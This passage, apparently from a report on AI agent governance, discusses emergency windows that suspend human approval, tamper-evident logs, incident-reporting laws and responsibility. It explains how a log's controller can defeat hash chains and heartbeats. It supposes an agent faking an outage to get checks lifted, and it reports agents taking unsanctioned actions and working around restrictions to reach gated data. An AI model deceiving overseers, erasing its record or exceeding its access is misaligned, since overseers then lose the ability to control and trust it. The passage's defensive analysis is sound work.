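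On balance, the company should be able to switch the gate off for a limited time, but only for actions it can easily reverse. For everything else, people should have their own emergency access, as in *Sovereign Execution Broker*. An engineer who rotates a leaked password by hand may make a mistake, but text planted by an attacker can't make her repeat it a hundred times.

To keep the window rare, the company should put most of its effort into following up after each incident, because making the window harder to open would also slow the response to real emergencies. Two signatures are enough to open it, but the people who signed should have to attend the review, and the company should fix whatever made the window necessary. If the same reason comes up twice in three months, the company should change the policy or repair the gate before anyone can use that reason again.

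The company can also monitor its reviewers' workload. At one minute per restart, checking the 02:00 window takes a little over an hour. If the same window opened every night, checking it would take 38 hours a month, almost a full working week, and the reviewer would probably start to skim.

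## How is a period without the gate recorded?

The gate normally records what the agent did and who approved it, so the company can check later. If an operator switches the gate off, the record may stop too, and the company will then know less about what the agent did while it could act without approval.

The log also tends to belong to the people whose decisions it covers. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a human approval as typically a click in a workflow tool, stored in a database that the tool's operator can change. Operators who opened a break-glass window without good reason could therefore remove the evidence afterwards. Even honest operators can't prove to an outsider that they haven't changed the log.

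### The record of the 02:00 window

After the review, the payments company's record of its window might look like this (with invented counts):

| Part of the record | Window bg-17, 6 October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 02:08 | Enforcement point |
| Closing | 02:31, when the approval service recovered | Enforcement point |
| Opened by | Incident lead and security engineer on call | Their signatures |
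| Reason | Approval service not responding, payments failing | Monitoring system |
| Check lifted | A person's approval for restarts of hung payment copies | Signed request |
| Agents covered | Every agent that can restart the payment service, though only the operations agent did | Signed request, gate's log |
| Actions meanwhile | 62 restarts, 2 refused restarts, 32 log reads | Gate's log, entries 4,102 to 4,259 |
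| Later review | Head of risk, 7 October: the restarts match the monitoring data, but a better rule would have made the window unnecessary | Reviewer's signature |

The request that the two staff signed that night named the action and the service, but it should also have named the agent and given the reason. Without the agent's name, the window covers every agent that can restart the payment service. If somebody writes down the reason the next day, they can easily make it sound better than it was.

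Each restart has two entries, one written before the gate forwards the call and one with the result. If the gate crashes in between, only the first entry exists, so an engineer knows to check what happened. The entries for restarts, refusals and log reads total 158, which matches the count of entry numbers from 4,102 to 4,259. The refusals matter because an agent that tries to restart healthy copies may have misread the logs or followed planted text. The reviewer adds her findings as a new entry and leaves the old ones unchanged.

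In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu record more for each action, including the context, the policy version, every evaluator's vote and the credential issued. Their median record takes 11.2 kilobytes. At that size, the 62 restarts would fill about 0.7 megabytes, so storage is no reason to leave anything out. They also treat missing evidence as a failure of authorisation, not just a gap in monitoring. By that standard, a restart without an entry was unauthorised even if it was the right thing to do.

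### Logging that stays on

In the 02:00 window, the approval service is down, but the enforcement point still records every call it forwards. A larger failure could stop the enforcement point as well. The company would then depend on logs kept by the systems the agent acts on. The software that manages the payment copies logs restarts, and the payment processor logs refunds.

The company should compare these logs with the gate's even when nothing has failed. A restart that appears only in the target's log bypassed the gate, while one that appears only in the gate's log either failed or never happened. He and Yu continuously match their records against CloudTrail, Amazon's log of calls to its cloud services.

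A second log helps only if the people who can suspend the gate can't delete its entries. The company could keep the log in a separate account controlled by the head of risk and send each entry there immediately. Errico recommends streaming events to a security platform within seconds, though his specification doesn't require it.

If the log store fails while the gate is down, the enforcement point can save entries on its own disk and send them later. It should store the opening entry before it lifts any check. If it can't store that entry anywhere, an engineer should do the work by hand.

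### How a chain of hashes exposes a deletion

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If H is the function that computes the hash, the first three hashes are

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

Suppose that the agent had restarted a healthy copy at 02:12 and cut off its payments. A log with only three entries might then look like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

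| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:08, window opened | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:12, healthy copy restarted | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 02:31, window closed | b940 | 52da |

If somebody deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains b940, but the entry now before it has the hash 7c1e. Anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. Changing the text of entry 2 also causes a mismatch, because its hash would no longer be b940.

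Someone who can rewrite the whole log can repair the chain. They delete entry 2, write 7c1e into entry 3 and compute a new hash for it, say e605. The two remaining entries now form a valid chain. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, and a million later entries would add only seconds.

He can delete the end of the log even more easily. If he removes entries 2 and 3, only entry 1 is left in the chain, and he has no links to repair.

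An outsider who has kept the last hash, 52da, can detect both changes, because neither of the shortened chains ends with it. The outsider doesn't need the entries. A real hash from the common SHA-256 function is 64 characters long, so the company could send its auditor one every minute without telling her anything about its payments.

Errico recommends a hash chain for each session's record but doesn't require one. He lists chained, append-only storage for receipts as a direction for future research.

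### What signed receipts add

A digital signature lets anyone with the matching public key check that a record hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it. The two designs here use signatures for different purposes:

| | Errico | Schrock |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Every action, including denied and deferred ones | Actions that a person has approved |
| Who signs | The gate | The approver for the action, the log's operator for the state of the log |
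| Result of the action | Included | Not included |
| Link to earlier receipts | Left to future research | The approver signs the hash of the latest receipt |

Errico's receipts would be suitable for recording the 62 restarts. Each one records the tool and its arguments, the session's context, the identities involved, the verdict, the rule behind it and the result. But the gate holds the signing key, so a company that controls the gate can sign a false receipt. It can also delete a receipt without invalidating the remaining signatures.

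His specification does not provide for a break-glass window, and it forbids any mode that bypasses policy evaluation. A window that lifted every check would clearly violate that ban. The 02:00 window probably would not, because the gate still evaluates each restart against the emergency rules and can identify those rules in the receipt.

Schrock's receipts would suit the opening of the window, which two people signed. His proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, written for his company, EMILIA Protocol. The version of 9 August 2026 expires on 10 February 2027. The draft recommends that approvers sign with a device that checks a PIN, fingerprint or face, so that the operator of the approval system can't sign for them. Schrock discourages an older arrangement in which the operator holds the keys and the receipt is evidence only of what the operator claims.

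Because the approver also signs the hash of the latest receipt, a deletion in the middle of the log is harder to hide. Someone who removes a receipt can't repair the next link unless the approver of the following receipt signs again, but they can still cut off the end of the log. Two approvals requested at the same moment may also refer to the same earlier receipt, and one of them could then be deleted without breaking any link. Schrock's list of offline checks doesn't include following these links, so an auditor has to do that separately.

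He also requires every receipt to state how strongly the system enforces approvals. In the weakest of his three classes, actions run regardless of approval and the receipts serve only for audit. A period with the gate fully off would belong in that class, so an outsider could spot it from the change of class, but the reference software doesn't write this field yet.

### Heartbeats that make a gap visible

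Chains and signatures protect only the entries that exist. If the gate writes nothing for half an hour and then starts again, the next entry links correctly to the last one before the gap, and the chain looks normal.

A heartbeat is a short message a system sends at regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened. The payments company's gate could send its auditor a signed heartbeat every minute with its current mode, the number of entries so far and the latest hash. At 02:07 it would report normal mode and 4,100 entries. The next messages would give the window's number, and at 02:32 the gate would report normal mode again, with 4,260 entries. The company could no longer remove the window from its log without contradicting messages the auditor already has.

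If the messages stop, the auditor's system can raise an alarm, but it can't identify the cause, because a crash, a broken network connection and a deliberate shutdown all look the same from outside. The company then has to explain the gap, and the target systems' logs can support or contradict its explanation. With one message a minute, a 40-second shutdown could fall between two messages and raise no alarm.

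The more serious weakness is that a heartbeat only shows that the gate is running. An engineer could give the agent a production password and leave the gate idle, still sending heartbeats on time. The auditor would see no activity overnight and could discover the restarts only by checking the target's own log.

### Outside witnesses and public logs

An auditor who keeps the company's hashes acts as a witness. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, applies the same idea across the web. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real site, and many authorities can issue one for any site. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Today Chrome and Safari reject a new public certificate unless it comes with evidence that the authority has submitted it to the logs. Website owners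 can search those logs for certificates they never requested.

These logs use a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries and keeps combining the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains. A short inclusion proof can then show that an entry is in the log, and a short consistency proof can show that a newer version of the log contains all of an older version unchanged. If an entry has been deleted, the consistency proof is impossible.

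Schrock uses the same structure. Each receipt includes an inclusion proof and a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size and root hash. His example log has 90,210 entries, so an inclusion proof needs at most 17 hashes. The holder can check the proof years later without contacting the company.

But a dishonest log operator could show one version to the auditor and another to the company's bank. Schrock therefore recommends that independent witnesses sign the checkpoints, or that their recipients compare them. Before signing, a witness must check the log's signature and any required proof that the new version extends the last one she accepted. Several servers run by one operator don't count as independent witnesses. Schrock acknowledges that comparing checkpoints can prove that two versions conflict but can't prove that either is complete. The formal models he uses to check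 the protocol's safety don't cover the checkpoints yet.

Witnesses also help establish when something happened. If the auditor receives the hash of the opening entry at 02:09, the entry existed by then, whatever the company's own clock shows. The company can keep the entries private, although it may have to tell customers or regulators more.

In Certificate Transparency, browsers give certificate authorities a strong reason to log certificates, because an unlogged one is of little use. A log of break-glass windows lacks this advantage, because a restart works whether or not it is logged. The company could have the target system refuse any call that lacks the log's signed confirmation, but then an outage of the log would also block the call. That seems acceptable for credential rotations but risky for restarts during an incident.

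The other advantage is that a website's owner can recognise a false certificate. An outsider who sees that the payments company opened a window at 02:08 cannot tell whether it was justified. She can show that nobody has rewritten the history, but the company still needs a reviewer who understands the incident.

### Does an intact log contain the answers?

A company may have a carefully protected log that doesn't show who authorised an action or which policy applied. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested how well simple checks detect such gaps. He constructed 64 records of agents' decisions in eight formats. Eight records were complete. The other 56 had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing policy or conflicting identities. Each check had to decide whether a record was sufficient to answer questions about one decision:

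| What the check looked for | Records accepted | Flawed records accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A trace linked to the decision | 56 | 48 |
| A valid data format | 56 | 48 |
| A ledger entry or similar audit record | 40 | 32 |
| Four kinds of document together | 8 | 0 |
| The specific rules of the record's format | 8 | 0 |

The third check accepted all eight records with the policy missing and all eight with the evidence of authority missing, much like a company that answers every question by pointing to its tamper-evident log. The log of the 02:00 window would have the same gaps if it listed 62 restarts but left out the emergency rules and the signed request.

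The error rates, 75% for the first two checks and 50% for the third, don't show how often real logs are inadequate. Seven in eight records were flawed by design, so a check that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. Solozobov worked alone and generated the correct answers from his own rules. The last two checks made no mistakes, but real logs may have less regular gaps than his test records. He also tested a program that judged eight properties of each record, such as the actor and the policy. It accepted no flawed record but classified only 56% of the properties correctly, so it is too unreliable to replace a reviewer.

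Even a complete record can be false. If the monitoring system wrongly reports that a copy has hung, the gate records the restart as justified, signs the entry and adds it to the chain. The witness then confirms that nobody has changed the entry. A signature proves that somebody used the incident lead's key. According to Schrock, it doesn't prove that she understood what she signed, and the link between the key and her name depends on a directory. Whoever controls that directory could register a second key under her name.

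None of these techniques can prove that the log contains every action, either. He and Yu define completeness as one full record for every proposed action, but they assume that nobody can silently change or delete the records and that the agent can't get around the gate. A reviewer can't assume either after a night when part of the gate was down. She should start with the target system's own list of restarts between 02:08 and 02:31 and look for each one in the gate's log. If the list shows 65 restarts, of which the gate logged 62 and an engineer did two by hand, one still needs an explanation.

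## Who has to be told that the gate was off, and when?

A complete record of the 02:00 window helps only people who know it happened. The two people at the payments company who opened the window know, and so does the head of risk. The company's regulator doesn't, and neither does a customer whose payment failed that night or a bank deciding whether to trust the company's agents.

Outsiders could learn that operators can open windows at all, that they opened one on a particular night, or what the agent did while it was open. A reasonable plan for the payments company might look like this:

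| Audience | That windows are possible | That operators opened one | What happened in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The emergency rules, in advance | Within 72 hours if it covered money, personal data or credentials, otherwise in quarterly totals | The full record on request |
| Affected people | A sentence in the customer terms | As soon as the company knows that it affected them | The action that affected them and how to challenge it |
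| Public | A short description on the website | Quarterly totals | A report if the window led to serious harm |

Four recent AI laws create duties to report incidents, but none of them would require this plan.

### What the reporting laws cover

The EU AI Act's reporting duty falls mainly on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that supply AI for uses the Act treats as especially risky. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

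Three US states have laws for frontier developers, which are companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The term covers four kinds of event:

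- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
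- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start later |
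| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Approved 29 September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

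All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date for New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the one for Illinois.

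It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect in Europe. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date, which appears to include Article 73. But according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect until those rules apply, though this is an inference from the dates, not an official position.

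The European deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It can file an incomplete report and add the missing facts later. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the gate counts as part of the system, engineers investigating a serious incident should tell the authorities before they try new gate settings.

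An organisation that only uses somebody else's AI system may also have to report. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider's obligations pass to this organisation, the deployer, if it can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours.

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September. The Latvian overview, which already includes the postponed dates, still lists the guidance as a draft.

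### Why a window rarely triggers a report

The payments company would probably not have to report its 02:00 window under any of the four laws. It hasn't trained a frontier model, and an agent that restarts services and issues refunds probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. Even if it were, the window caused no serious harm. But a provider would have to report a death caused by a high-risk system even if every check had been on and a person had approved the action.

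A model deceiving its developer is the only item on the state laws' list that requires neither injury nor damage. It is also the closest to a problem with a gate, but it concerns a model that evades its controls, not an operator who lifts a check for half an hour. Suppose an agent faked an outage so that engineers would lift the check. If the engineers worked for the model's developer and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it. If they worked for the payments company, the agent would have deceived the developer's customer, which the definition doesn't seem to cover.

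The state laws also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, starting in 2028 in Illinois. The framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including risk from models that circumvent oversight. A developer could describe its emergency windows there, but they aren't on the list of required topics. An earlier draft of the California bill required a disclosure about the ability to shut down a model in a critical incident, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted list doesn't include it.

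The published framework can still make an emergency window legally relevant. Large developers must comply with their frameworks and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so. If a developer promises in its framework that a person will approve every change to production systems, opening an emergency window breaks that promise unless the framework allows for it. A developer therefore has good reason to say publicly, before it needs a window, that it may open one and on what terms.

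Neither Article 73 nor the reporting and transparency sections of the three state laws require a company to publish the times when an agent's gate was off. Rules on payments or data protection, or a contract with a bank, may still require the company to notify someone if an unchecked action moves money or exposes personal data. A requirement to report every suspension, harmful or not, would have a precedent, since EU police must notify two authorities every time they use live facial recognition.

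### How much of a report reaches the public

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn very little. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From 1 January 2027, California will produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois by 1 January 2029. The annual reports go to the governor and the legislature or its leaders, and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

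A bank reading California's report could see how many critical incidents the state had reviewed, but not whether one supplier was responsible for most of them. The report would also leave out periods when the gate was off but no harm resulted, because developers don't have to report those. An incident that a developer reported in January 2027, just after the state produced its first report, might not appear in a total until a year later.

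Members of the public can report incidents too. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), links to a portal where they and developers can do so confidentially. That helps if someone has seen harm, but a customer whose payment failed at 02:12 can't report that the gate was off if nobody has told her.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted materials and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor who looked at how often the developer had suspended its own checks could make that public, although the law doesn't specifically require it.

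### What developers disclosed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 suggest how long disclosure takes when agents do something they shouldn't. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute stopped on 28 July, according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about military use of AI. The institute reported this in August. It also disclosed that it had deliberately enabled internet access and that the developers' cyber classifiers, which are meant to stop hacking, were off.

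That is the closest any of these cases comes to disclosing a suspended check. Without it, a reader might assume the agents had got past the classifiers. But the institute had planned the suspension, so we can't infer from the disclosure how a company would report a check that tired staff switched off at two in the morning.

Access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, took longer to be reported. The access happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after discovering it. A 72-hour limit starting at discovery would have removed most of the delay after discovery, but only if the access counted as a reportable incident. Under the state laws' definition, it would count only if it had caused serious harm or involved deceiving the developer.

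But more than half of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew, and no reporting deadline can shorten that part. An emergency window is easier to report quickly because the operators know about it from the moment they open it, so a deadline can start then rather than when someone discovers harm.

On 30 July and 9 October, Anthropic published reports on unintended actions by its models. The July report covered tests, and the October report also covered the company's internal use of its models. According to Eurasia Review, the October report included cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach gated data. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and several had occurred in regular use.

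Reporting minor cases lets outsiders learn from them before a similar action does serious damage. But the two reports don't show whether Claude's behaviour got better or worse between July and October, because a company that looks in more places will find more cases. An honest report can also be incomplete. For example, Anthropic's review of its test sessions missed the January incident.

All these disclosures also start from something an agent did. A company could publish every unwanted action its agents took and still leave out a hundred periods when the gate was off and nothing went wrong. Outsiders would need to know about those periods to judge whether the company was careful or lucky.

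### The case for publishing windows, and against it

Publication makes misuse harder to hide. An incident lead who knows that outsiders will see each suspension has a reason not to suspend approval just to clear a slow queue. Outsiders can also notice a pattern that the company has got used to. Researchers needed the access logs to discover that Norwegian hospital staff used emergency access routinely. If the hospitals had reported only proven misuse, the much larger number of ordinary exceptions would have stayed hidden.

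The most obvious danger is that attackers can learn from a notice when to strike. If the payments company had announced its window at 02:08, anyone who read the announcement would have had 23 minutes to try planting text in the agent's logs. The narrow limits would have protected the company fairly well, since the agent could restart only hung copies, but looser limits would have given attackers a real opportunity.

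A detailed report can also harm customers. If the company published the time and exact amount of each refund made during a window, someone who knew a customer had complained that night might be able to identify her payment. Describing the broken component could help attackers if the company hadn't repaired it yet.

Staff may also avoid opening a window they need if they expect it to be publicized. In the 02:00 example, the window saved about 4,500 euros at an expected cost of 38 euros, so the company would lose about 4,460 euros if fear of publicity stopped staff from opening it. To make up for that loss, publicity would have to prevent about 117 needless windows with the same expected cost.

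Publication is most valuable for windows the company should hardly ever open, such as those that lift the checks on refunds. One planted comment could cost 5,000 euros during such a window, so preventing a single successful attack would more than cover the loss from a useful restart window that nobody opened. For narrow windows, the company should choose a form of publication that doesn't single out the people on duty.

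If engineers are discouraged from opening a window and go around the gate instead, the published number falls and the company looks safer than it is. An auditor should therefore check the number against the target systems' own logs.

### Delayed notices, totals and full reports

Delaying the notice avoids alerting attackers while the gate is off. Once the gate is back on and the company has repaired the fault, attackers can do little with the notice. The delay needs a maximum, because otherwise a company could keep the lapse secret by never finishing the repair. Security researchers similarly tell a software maker about a flaw privately, then publish it after a set period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it.

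Delaying the public notice does little to protect customers, whose details are just as private three months later. It may not reassure staff much either, since they still know the notice is coming. It also makes the notice less useful to anyone who has to act quickly. However long the company delays the public notice, it should contact affected people directly, so that a customer who didn't receive her refund doesn't have to wait for a quarterly publication.

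Quarterly totals protect both customers and staff better, but a simple count is easy to distort. Suppose one company opens 16 windows of 30 minutes, each for restarting a single service, and another opens one window of eight hours for refunds. Both had checks off for eight hours in total. By the count, the second company looks sixteen times better, even though its window was far more dangerous. The totals should therefore show, for each type of check lifted:

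- the number of windows and their total length
- the number of actions the agent took in them
- the number of actions that a reviewer later judged wrong
- the number of windows that nobody has reviewed yet

They should also name the company. The states' anonymised totals may help lawmakers see whether incidents are becoming more common, but a bank can't use them to choose a supplier. If a quarter has only one or two windows, someone who remembers an outage on 6 October may guess which window the figures describe, but that is usually harmless after a delay.

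Only full reports let outsiders judge whether opening a window was justified. They also take the most work and pose the highest risk to customers and staff, so the company should reserve them for windows that led to serious harm or broke its emergency rules. The published version can refer to "the incident lead" without naming her.

The company could adopt the state laws' sensible rule for redactions. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, and investigators can still ask for the original.

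A report should be equally open about what the company doesn't know. The article in Eurasia Review distinguishes evidence that a system exceeded its authority, evidence that people couldn't contain it in time, and missing evidence, which leaves control "unverified". If the company can't account for one of the night's restarts, it should say so in the report. The EU allows an incomplete first report, with a full one to follow. This is a better model than waiting until the investigation is complete, which would make the report tidier but could delay bad news indefinitely.

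### Letting affected people question an action

Telling people about an action is of limited use if they have nobody to complain to. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a log can be evidence but is not accountability in itself, because someone must also be able to question the action and get it corrected. They point out that different people need different information. An auditor, for example, needs the permissions and policy versions, while a person affected by an action may need only to know what the agent did, under what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected.

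They also examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which parts of this process were clearly visible:

| Feature | Documents where it was clearly visible |
|---|---|
| Access to tools through the surrounding software | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| The points where someone can stop an action | 6 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
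| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have complaint procedures that such documents don't describe. The table therefore can't show how many agents lack such a procedure. Still, it suggests that people who write about agents pay far more attention to recording actions than to letting anyone dispute them.

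Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience its own view of an action, with all views linked to the same identifier and source record. At the payments company, a customer whose payment failed could receive a message with a reference number, a short explanation and a contact. Staff could use the number to find the entry in the gate's log and see that the agent restarted a healthy copy of the service at 02:12, during window bg-17. The customer doesn't need to know about the other 61 restarts, but she should be told that no person approved the one that affected her, because she might otherwise assume that somebody had considered her case.

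### Notifying a legislature

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter duty for governments. They would have to notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that the government had established who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed whether the operation was proportionate. The oversight body would then publish a redacted summary.

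The proposal doesn't cover companies' agents and excludes purely defensive tools. Its most useful idea for emergency windows is to start the deadline at authorisation, so nobody has to wait for harm or argue about whether it was serious enough. For the payments company, that would be 02:08, when the second person signed.

Malik and colleagues also expect that officials could satisfy a written duty with empty paperwork, so they propose letting the oversight body question, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed the system. A written justification is easy to invent, but several people would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning. A regulator could likewise interview the two people who opened a window if the written reason looked weak or the same reason kept recurring.

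Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of their argument about questioning, which they call a design inference. They also found that at most one of the six oversight bodies they compared could lawfully receive such a notice today. In several countries, the same law that gives a committee access to secret material also withholds particular operations from it. Financial regulators may have broader powers to ask a payments company for its records, but they can ask about a particular window only if they know it happened.

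## Who answers for an approved action or an open window?

If an agent's action harms customers, somebody has to explain it, somebody has to pay to put it right, and somebody may deserve a penalty. These can be different parties. The payments company can compensate a customer before it finds out whether an engineer was careless.

A fair way to divide the blame is by what each party could know and change at the time. The parties are the approver, the people who opened a break-glass window, the organisation that runs the agent, and the supplier of the agent or the gate.

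### A poor summary and a faulty monitor

Suppose that at 02:10 the agent proposes to replace the payments database password and destroy the old one immediately. The approval screen shows only the agent's summary, "routine rotation, no downtime expected", and a link to the full call. The security engineer approves without following the link. Fourteen services lose their connection, and payments stop for an hour.

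On another night, two staff open a 30-minute window at 02:08 so that the agent can restart hung copies of the payment service without a person's approval. At 02:15 a fault causes the monitoring system to report healthy copies as hung. The agent restarts 20 of them before the security engineer halts it at 02:20. Each mistaken restart costs 50 euros, so the damage is 1,000 euros.

| Party | The rotation | The window |
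|---|---|---|
| Approver | Knew only the summary, but could have opened the link or refused | Had no part in it, because the window lifted her check |
| People who opened the window | Had no part in it | Knew that approvals were down and payments failing, but could not foresee the later fault |
| Organisation | Knew what the screen left out, and could have changed the screen, the workload and the policy | Chose to rely on one monitoring system, and could have required a second signal |
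| Supplier | Could have made the gate show the exact arguments by default | Could have warned customers about relying on a single signal |

In the rotation case, the company bears most of the responsibility. If the engineer had received 60 requests since midnight, reviewing them properly at three minutes each would have taken 180 minutes, and she had 130. The company could also have made any rotation without an overlap a hard deny, which would have prevented the outage whoever was on duty.

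If the screen had shown that the old password would stop working at once and that fourteen services used it, and she had approved the action within seconds on a quiet night, her share of the responsibility would be much larger, though the harm to customers would be the same.

In the window case, perhaps nobody deserves a penalty. The two people who signed should explain why they thought a window was necessary, and the engineer should explain what she saw between 02:15 and 02:20. The company still pays for the damage. If the gate had failed to close the window at 02:38 and the agent had done the damage at 02:45, the supplier would have to explain the defect, and the company would have to explain why its tests missed it.

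### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human takes the blame for something she could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

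The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how rules can also leave the blame with the human operator. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and their mistakes led to a crash that killed all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame.

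An agent's supplier could create the same situation with a contract that makes the customer's approver responsible for every action she approves. Under that contract, the gate would count as working correctly whenever it displayed a prompt, even a misleading one. Elish describes a similar 2015 Tesla proposal, under which drivers would have approved the car's lane changes by clicking on a turn signal.

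Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is, and she examines public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The operator doesn't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months studying the causes by the time the public heard of the accidents.

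A person in a crumple zone may also have made a real mistake. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, people questioned whether the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber's software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and its self-driving mode had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The driver's possible inattention doesn't excuse those design decisions.

### When it is fair to name an approver

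Approvals still shouldn't be anonymous. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way. If no individual has to explain a decision, each department can blame another. Philosophers and engineers call this the problem of many hands.

But the approver needs time, information and the power to refuse. An article on agent governance published by Mondaq dismisses approvers as "decorative trim" if they lack the time, context or expertise to evaluate a request. It also warns that a professional who has what she needs but always defers to the agent may have abandoned the independent judgement her job requires. Both points seem right. In the rotation case, the approver may or may not be responsible, depending on what the screen showed and how many requests were in the queue.

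The company can test these conditions before anything goes wrong. It can calculate how much time an approver has for each request, compare what her screen shows with what the action would do, and check what happened to the last few people who refused. If nobody has ever refused, the company should find out why, since the experiments on approval suggest that people approve many dangerous actions.

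Senior approvers may notice more, but only if they have time to look. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The column also argues that blaming the last person to decide can be unfair and may leave the structural problem in place. If the payments company dismisses its engineer and keeps the same screen, her replacement will probably make the same mistake.

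When requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, whoever decided to handle them that way should answer for the result. That may be the head of operations, whose name never appears on an approval.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds oversight measures into the system, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

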